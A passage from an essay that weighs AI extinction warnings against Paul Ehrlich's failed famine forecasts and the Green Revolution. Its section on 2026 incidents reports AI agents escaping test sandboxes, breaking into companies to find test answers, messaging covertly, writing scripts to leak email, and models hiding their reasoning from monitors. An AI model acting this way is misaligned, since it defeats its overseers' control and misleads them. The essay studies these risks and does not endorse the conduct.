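This is an observation selection effect, which means that the evidence people can collect depends on their being there to collect it. If 1,000 planets each faced 20 dangers, and every danger had a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, about 122 planets would survive all 20 (1,000 × 0.9²⁰). If the chance were only 0.1 per cent, about 980 would survive. Historians on every surviving planet, dangerous or safe, could draw up the same list of 20 warnings that did not come true. For warnings of extinction, the column of zeros in the table is therefore weaker evidence than it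 looks.

Survival may still be some evidence of safety. Of the 1,102 surviving planets, 980 are safe, so a historian who knew only that their planet had survived should be about 89 per cent confident that it was safe. Philosophers disagree about whether people on Earth can reason in this way, since they can't compare themselves with the inhabitants of other planets, and those who had died wouldn't be there to reason. John Leslie's doomsday argument raises the same kind of dispute.

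The effect does not excuse Ehrlich's failed forecasts. If 200 million people had starved in the 1970s, more than three billion others would have lived to record it. Famines, copper shortages, industrial collapses and most wars leave witnesses, so when a predicted one doesn't happen, that counts fully against the forecast. Ehrlich's remark that the planet would soon be unable to support humanity comes closer to a prediction of extinction, but he expected rationing and mass hunger first, and people would have been alive to observe those.

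So the selection effect divides the critics' lists in two. Most entries, including nearly all of those from the 1970s, are about disasters that survivors could have seen. They are good evidence that their authors forecast badly, but weaker evidence about extinction, because they didn't predict it. The few entries that did predict extinction can't have been right, because no one would be alive to read them if they had been.

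But people who warn about AI can't use the effect as a general excuse. It weakens one kind of evidence for safety, but it isn't evidence of danger. It also doesn't apply to the smaller disasters that might come first. If AI never causes an accident that kills even a thousand people, that will count against the warnings, except those that predict the first serious accident will kill everyone.

### Whether societies produce doom on demand

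The second argument concerns where warnings come from. *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* traces popular fear that technology will destroy civilisation to the First World War. Its history shows little sign of this fear in the 1770s, when steam power was spreading, or in the 1860s, when trains and factories were changing daily life. Intellectuals in the 1860s did worry that coal would run out, but the public took almost no notice. After 1918 the fear was widespread, and it has since moved from one technology to the next.

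In *The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule* (2024), Tyler Austin Harper identified earlier waves of panic. New theories about fossils and geology set off talk of extinction in England in the early nineteenth century, and experts stirred up fears of famine in the 1960s and 1970s. Lewis thought that later fears were modeled on the fear of nuclear weapons, and that the internet, competition for attention and a loss of faith in democratic government had spread them.

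Others compare the warnings with religious prophecy. Just Tech's *The AI Apocalypse* describes a sequence common to such stories, in which a prophet warns of a catastrophe, a time of suffering follows, and finally humanity's survival is at stake. The critic Frank Kermode remarked that apocalypse "can be disconfirmed without being discredited". Breakthrough Journal's *After Revelatory Environmentalism* recalls the Millerites, tens of thousands of Americans who waited on hilltops for Christ's return on 22 October 1844. Some later decided that they had merely misread the signs.

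These histories may well explain why the public is so ready to listen to warnings about AI. They can't show whether a particular warning is true, because a real danger would produce the same story. A doctor who warns a smoker also predicts suffering and then a struggle for life. Lewis himself supplied the best counterexample when he allowed that nuclear war "alone posed real existential threat". The culture that produced the false alarms on his list also produced one that he thought justified. If people would issue such warnings at the same rate whether or not the danger was real, then a new warning isn't evidence either way, and the sensible response is to ignore it and examine the AI systems themselves.

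Schliesser (2026), in *Existential Risks in an Age of Science*, finds that those who dread climate change and those who dread AI are almost entirely different people. Some of those who dread AI are optimists about the climate. This is also evidence against a simple version of the argument, in which the same alarmists move from one fear to the next. The timing fits that version better, since The Spectator Australia's *No sacred cows* observes that the new prophets appeared just as "the bottom fell out of the market for climate alarmism".

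The philosopher Eric Schliesser also describes how astronomers worried, after Newton published his theory of gravity, that the solar system might be unstable and the planets might collide. Working on the problem led them to new mathematics, and they found the system more stable than they had feared. Schliesser doubts that any discovery could calm people about AI in the same way, because machines may soon design their successors and people can't check the steps quickly enough to intervene. He is probably too pessimistic, since a reliable way of checking those steps would be such a discovery. But his example suggests that it is better to ask whether research can settle the fear about AI than to count how many prophets have been wrong.

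### Who gains from the warnings

The argument from motives is the most popular of the three. *Who Benefits from Apocalyptic Claims About AI?* suggests that panic makes technology journalists look important and could hand Silicon Valley the powers of government. It quotes Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, who called the "doomers" fabulous at getting publicity and thought they had raised close to a billion dollars. Philip Ball accuses the industry of cultivating a myth of super-smart men whose creations are so brilliant that they are dangerous. In Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios*, the security researcher Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade says such fears help the leading companies recruit. Arc Digital's *Fear of Hypothetical AI Scenarios Distract from the Real World Problems* argues that these fears distract people from the harm AI is already doing.

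Some of this is surely true, and it is a reason to discount a company's claims about the power of its own products. The argument is less convincing when applied to the people who made the news. Coxon left his job, and Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 to speak more freely. Guerrero-Saade sits on an advisory council at OpenAI, yet dismisses the fears that he thinks benefit such companies. The sceptics have interests too, since anyone who wants to sell AI without new regulation would like people to believe it is safe.

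Robinson Meyer, a climate journalist, proposed the oil company Exxon as a precedent instead of Ehrlich. Robson quotes him at length in *Artificial insinuations* to mock him. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, Exxon's scientists told its executives that burning fossil fuels could have "potentially catastrophic" effects on the climate. The executives later chose to cast doubt on the science. The industry's own scientists were right, and the company had an interest in denying it. Geoffrey Supran and colleagues found in 2023 that most of the scientists' warming forecasts had been accurate.

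John Robson replies that nobody kept climate change secret, because politicians, journalists and even oil executives have talked about it for thirty years. He is right that the parallel is loose, and it is even looser for AI, where company leaders have issued many of the warnings themselves. But a single case is enough to show that an insider's warning can be true. Readers can use a person's motives to judge how far to trust their word, but not to judge whether a machine is dangerous.

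### How much the sceptics concede

Few of the more careful sceptics rest their case on the record of failed forecasts alone. *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* grants that each prediction has its own reasoning, which readers should judge separately. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* calls machine uprisings a science-fiction trope and argues that AI is likelier to save humanity than to destroy it, for example by speeding up vaccines. But it accepts that AI can be dangerous and that independent experts should test the most powerful systems. Harper wanted governments to treat AI and other existential risks as "urgent public priorities". He objected to certainty about catastrophe, because people who are sure of it feel excused from acting.

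A *New York Times* essay, which Antena 3's *Gândirea apocaliptică* summarises in Romanian, placed Coxon after a series of alarms about the climate and Covid. The essay acknowledged that some of these panics will prove more far-sighted than others, but criticised prophets for presenting a rising trend as the possible fate of all humanity. Ehrlich did that with population, and some forecasters now do it with AI capabilities, so the comparison is a good one on this point.

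The American Conservative's *Will AI Kill Us All?* concludes that earlier failed forecasts don't allow people to dismiss the AI warnings "so casually", although those failures had made its writer sceptical. He had practised hiding under a school desk from Soviet missiles, then lived through predictions of nuclear winter and several climate deadlines. He asked the scientists to be much more specific about what they fear. Coxon has admitted that he needs to work on this, and that "it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios".

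## 2023–2026: Whether what averted the 1970s famines could avert an AI catastrophe

The famines Paul Ehrlich predicted for the 1970s did not happen, mainly because of new varieties of wheat and rice and prices that rewarded farmers for growing more. Falling birth rates helped only later. His record is relevant to AI only to the extent that similar causes exist now.

### Why the famines didn't come

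Traditional wheat has long stalks, so if a farmer gives it plenty of fertiliser, the heads grow heavy and the plants fall over. Breeders in Mexico crossed it with short, stiff-stalked strains that could carry the extra grain, and breeders in the Philippines did much the same with rice. India's average wheat yield rose from 0.8 tonnes per hectare in the 1960s to about 3 in the 1990s, and its rice yield doubled, according to *Expected increase in staple crop imports in water-scarce countries in 2050*.

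Fertiliser and irrigation also contributed. Breeders released new varieties of different crops in different years, and Gollin, Hansen and Wingender (2021), in *Two Blades of Grass*, used this to isolate the effect of the seeds. In 90 developing countries, they compared the yields of crops that already had new varieties with those of crops that didn't. They estimated that the seeds raised food-crop yields by 44 per cent between 1965 and 2010. Without them, yields in 2010 would have been about 31 per cent lower (1 ÷ 1.44 ≈ 0.69).

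Without the Green Revolution, farmers would have ploughed more land and governments would have imported more grain, so people wouldn't have eaten 31 per cent less. *Lessons From the Aftermaths of Green Revolution on Food System and Health* puts the loss of calories at 11 to 13 per cent. A model in *Adoption of improved crop varieties limited biodiversity losses* gives a much smaller global effect, with output 226 million tonnes lower and prices less than 2 per cent higher. But a small change in the world average could still have meant famine in India, which could barely pay for imports in 1966.

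The Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy, an American campaign group, denies that the new varieties were a primary cause of the fall in hunger. It complains that defenders of the varieties rely mainly on being unable to imagine where else the food could have come from. Defenders can answer this complaint with the comparison between crops as far as yields go, but the comparison doesn't show who got to eat the grain.

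Unmitigated Risk's *History Doesn’t Repeat, But It Rhymes* (2025), a post on a personal blog, gives prices most of the credit for averting the famines. The post argues that scarcity made food more expensive, so farmers and traders could profit by supplying more of it. This did happen when the price of wheat roughly tripled between 1972 and 1974, and American farmers planted land they had been leaving idle. But foundations and governments, not investors seeking a profit, paid for the new seeds. They gave the results away, and farmers passed seed on to their neighbours. High prices can also kill people who can't afford food. The economist Amartya Sen found that Bangladesh had more food per head in the famine year of 1974 than in the years on either side, but floods had put labourers out of work, so they couldn't afford rice.

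Falling birth rates came too late to matter in the 1970s. Ehrlich expected the population to double every 37 years, which would have taken it from 3.5 billion in 1968 to about 4.4 billion in 1980, almost exactly the actual figure. Growth has since slowed, and there are now 8.3 billion people instead of the 10.4 billion that rate would have produced. In the University of Michigan's *Lam says food production, urbanization, education mitigated “population bomb”*, the economist David Lam credits city life and schooling as well as food with defusing the danger. Better harvests also helped to slow population growth, whereas Malthus would have expected them to increase it. Gollin and colleagues estimated that if the new crop varieties had come ten years later, developing countries would have had 223 million more people in 2010.

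### Whether the warnings helped

Ehrlich published *The Population Bomb* in 1968, too late to inspire the first new varieties of wheat and rice. The Rockefeller Foundation had been paying for wheat research in Mexico since the 1940s, and the International Rice Research Institute opened in 1960. India bought 18,000 tonnes of Mexican seed wheat in 1966.

Earlier fears of famine did help, however. Gollin and colleagues write that the research focused on countries that seemed at risk of famine and political crisis, partly because the United States feared agrarian revolutions. The best argument for giving warnings is that donors acted on one here and paid for a remedy.

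Ehrlich may have done more to reduce births. *Population decline* credits him with inspiring a generation of biologists to study how to control human fertility. Demographers attribute about half the fall in birth rates to people wanting smaller families and much of the rest to fewer unwanted births, so better contraception mattered. But the pill had been on sale since 1960, and nobody has measured how much of the later research Ehrlich inspired.

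### The accidents and pauses of 2026

AI companies had a series of accidents to learn from in 2026, as farmers learn from a bad harvest. The best known began as a test of how well OpenAI's models could break into software. The agents were meant to work separately and offline. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they left one another messages in a shared software store, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the test's answers.

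KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists many of the cases below. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) covers the wiki case, and Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* covers the email scripts.

| Made public | What happened | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face | OpenAI paused some training in August |
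| 30 July | Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its model Claude had broken into three organisations | Anthropic paused some training |
| 5 August | Meta's Muse had broken into another company during a security test | Meta blamed an error in the set-up |
| 4 September | Outside researchers had found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a disused German wiki | OpenAI admitted that it hadn't disclosed this and promised disclosure rules |
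| 18 September | Google's Gemini had broken into three companies in May | Google disclosed this after *The Wall Street Journal* asked |
| Late September | An OpenAI research model had reached the internet through a configuration error | OpenAI paused training again, until 1 October |
| 28 September | OpenAI's researchers had voiced concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI held the model back |
| 18 November | An OpenAI agent had written scripts to copy outgoing email secretly to an outsider, but hadn't run them | OpenAI said it was uncertain of the cause |
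| 30 November | No incident | Anthropic delayed training its next flagship model by at least six weeks |

An optimist can read the table as evidence that AI companies are correcting their mistakes. OpenAI moved resources to safety during its first pause (Heath 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*), then started a new process for staff to report safety problems (Fried and Sabin 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Anthropic paused too, although it had previously said that it wouldn't need to if it followed its own safeguards (Mills and Sabin 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). OpenAI also became quicker to react. The security alert on 19 July came nearly ten weeks after the agents' first unauthorised message on 12 May, but OpenAI paused training within a week of the escape in September.

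The same events can also support a pessimistic view. An OpenAI team noticed some of the messages in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how much the agents were communicating. They rebuilt the software store and restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) quotes OpenAI's later concession that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI had improved its defences before the September escape, but the journalist Jeremy Kahn reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) that the improvements had proved insufficient. Outsiders brought several of the cases to light.

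Counting incidents doesn't settle the argument. In late September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that the companies and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of them. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the month to 7 August, up 8 per cent from an earlier peak of 10.5 in March. If people had given agents twice as much work by August, to take a hypothetical figure, the rate per task would have fallen by nearly half. Journalists and researchers were also looking harder for incidents after the Hugging Face attack. But a falling rate is little comfort if one escape could cause a catastrophe.

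Some sceptics blame people. The Los Angeles Times quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who blamed "the humans who failed at engineering safe testing conditions". She is right that OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards for its July tests, and the cases at Meta and in September also involved faulty set-ups. But this is reassuring only if one expects engineers to stop making such mistakes. Operators' errors were part of the danger at Three Mile Island, and people did not take them as proof that the reactor was safe.

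Optimists and pessimists both expect accidents followed by repairs, but they disagree about whether the repairs will still work on more capable models. The worrying evidence is a November report by Axios, based on more than two dozen sources and relayed in International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Some unreleased models had reportedly concealed how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. Unnamed sources are weak support for such a serious claim. If it is true, it threatens the whole process of correction, because people have to see that something has gone wrong before they can fix it, and a model, unlike a failing wheat field, could hide its faults from inspectors.

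### Demand, research and regulation

Commercial demand gives AI companies some reason to make their systems reliable, since a company whose agents delete customers' files will lose customers. Hindustan Times reports that several American banks are restricting what their agents can access and working out how to stop one that exceeds its authority. But Hugging Face wasn't the customer in July, and buyers have much less reason to pay for the safety of strangers. They also pay for speed and ability, so demand rewards companies for building more powerful agents as well as safer ones. A farmer reduces hunger by supplying the food a hungry person wants, but no market connects buyers' demand to the prevention of human extinction in this way.

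Safety research is a closer counterpart to plant breeding, because people can fund it deliberately and share the results. OpenAI describes turning a long-running model's failures into tests. When its engineers improved a model's results on those tests, the model behaved more safely in real use. In November Anthropic was moving more than a hundred additional employees to safety and related work, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

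Scale made a great difference to breeding. Around 1960, India's rice researchers were making a few dozen crosses a year, while the new institute in the Philippines averaged more than 2,500 a year in its early years. Most importantly, though, the new wheat already existed when Ehrlich published, and he knew about it but underrated it. Nobody claims to have an equivalent for superintelligent AI. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September that the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning a way to make such a system reliably pursue what people want.

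Regulation could make up for weak demand by requiring companies to protect outsiders. In September the Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister called for mandatory tests before release and a legal ban on systems that fail them. Grande (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* that on 30 November the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI pointed to their own pauses when they asked for stricter rules. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants American law to require risk assessments before each training run and to place independent assessors inside the companies.

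Outside checks would address a gap in a voluntary system, where a company can resume training before anyone outside has verified that it fixed known flaws. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found a flaw at OpenAI that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

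### Where the comparison breaks down

A food shortage develops over months, so other countries have time to send grain, as the United States did in 1966. Loss of control over AI might come without warning, and survivors might have no second chance, which was Bostrom's argument about trial and error. But the accidents of 2026 built up over time, with agents exchanging messages for two months before they attacked Hugging Face. Someone who thinks a catastrophe would be sudden has to explain why the earlier stages would be invisible or come too close together for people to react. Possible explanations include concealed reasoning and AI systems that speed up their own development.

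Ehrlich was an expert on butterflies, and many population experts disagreed with him. According to *Attending to history in climate change–demography research*, Ansley Coale implicitly criticised *The Population Bomb* in his 1968 presidential address to American demographers, and only a few demographers joined the alarmists. Many of today's warnings about AI, by contrast, come from people who build it. This is a reason to take them more seriously, but a smaller one than it seems. Norman Borlaug, who bred the new wheat, warned in his 1970 Nobel lecture that it had given humanity a breathing space of perhaps three decades, and that people must also curb population growth. Despite his expertise in wheat, he underestimated what later farmers and families would do. AI developers may likewise know their systems well and misjudge how governments and customers will respond.

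Technology was the remedy for famine, whereas AI is the hazard, though researchers are also using it as part of the remedy. Before resuming training in October, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its defences, and they found flaws that the company then fixed. One was in Brotli, a data-compression tool used by popular web software, so the exercise made many other systems safer too. But an agent that can find a flaw for a defender can also find one to help itself escape. The new wheat had side effects, including badly depleted groundwater in parts of India, but it didn't become harder to control as breeders improved it.

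### What population policy cost

India's experience contradicts Ehrlich's view that acting on his warning was safe even if he was wrong. In 1975 Prime Minister Indira Gandhi suspended civil liberties, and in the year from April 1976 her government sterilised about 8 million people, most of them men. Officials had quotas, and in some places they withheld wages, ration cards or licences from people who refused. A government commission later recorded nearly 1,800 deaths after the operations. Voters removed Gandhi in 1977, and the number of sterilisations fell sharply.

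Foreign fears of overpopulation certainly contributed. President Lyndon Johnson sent wheat to India in 1966 on the condition that the country speed up its family planning campaign, according to *Human Carrying Capacity and Human Health*. This was two years before Ehrlich's book, so it is evidence against the wider movement, not Ehrlich in particular. Vox makes the more defensible charge that Ehrlich popularised a "population-panic worldview" that influenced coercive policies in India and China.

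In China, the documented influence came through Song Jian and the modellers he met in Europe. Compulsion may also have achieved less than its supporters claimed. Chinese women had nearly six children each on average in 1970 and fewer than three in 1979, before the one-child policy applied nationwide, though officials were already putting heavy pressure on families. According to Reason, China's population will fall by more than half by 2100 on present trends. The policy can't be the only cause, because South Korea has an even lower birth rate and never had such a limit. But the Chinese government forced millions of women to have abortions to reduce a birth rate that was already falling.

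### What slowing AI would cost

Critics of a slowdown say it would delay cures and economic growth and let less careful developers take the lead. Amodei shares some of these worries. In the essay announcing Anthropic's delay, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

Gollin and colleagues estimated that a ten-year delay in the new crops would have reduced income per head in developing countries by 17 per cent in 2010, and cost the world $83 trillion in all. If AI is worth as much as the crops and the cost is proportional to the delay, delaying the whole industry by six weeks (about 1/87 of ten years) would cost nearly $1 trillion.

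To compare this with the risk of extinction, suppose also that each life is worth $1 million, an invented figure and a low one by the standards of rich countries. The 8.3 billion people alive are then worth $8,300 trillion. A delay pays for itself if it cuts the chance of extinction by at least

cost of the delay ÷ value of everyone alive

| Delay to the whole industry | Cost | Cut in extinction risk needed |
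|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | About $1 trillion | 0.012 percentage points |
| Ten years | $83 trillion | 1 percentage point |

On these assumptions, the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent risk is too low to justify a ten-year delay, even if the delay removed all the danger. The AI experts' 3 per cent would justify it if the delay removed a third of the danger. A six-week delay would be worth it on either estimate if it removed about a thirtieth of the danger. AI may be worth far more than new wheat, in which case any delay would have to remove more of the danger to be justified. A delay that let a reckless rival catch up wouldn't reduce the risk, so the benefit of delaying depends on who else slows down.

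Defenders of the AI proposals reply that these measures differ in kind from population control. Testing a model doesn't violate anyone's body. If Anthropic delays training a model, it can still train it later, whereas many of the men sterilised in 1976 could never have another child. Poor Indians also suffered for a mistake made largely by foreign experts and Indian officials, while an AI company that postpones a product bears much of the cost itself. The delay may still harm others, such as patients waiting for a new drug.

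This is a good reply for audits, disclosure rules and short delays, but a weaker one for long bans. India's programme also began with voluntary clinics and small payments, and officials turned to force when too few people came forward. A worldwide ban on training powerful models would need inspectors in every country with enough chips, and some way to deal with governments that refused them. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that states should be willing to bomb data centres that broke such a ban, which could start a war over a danger that might not exist.
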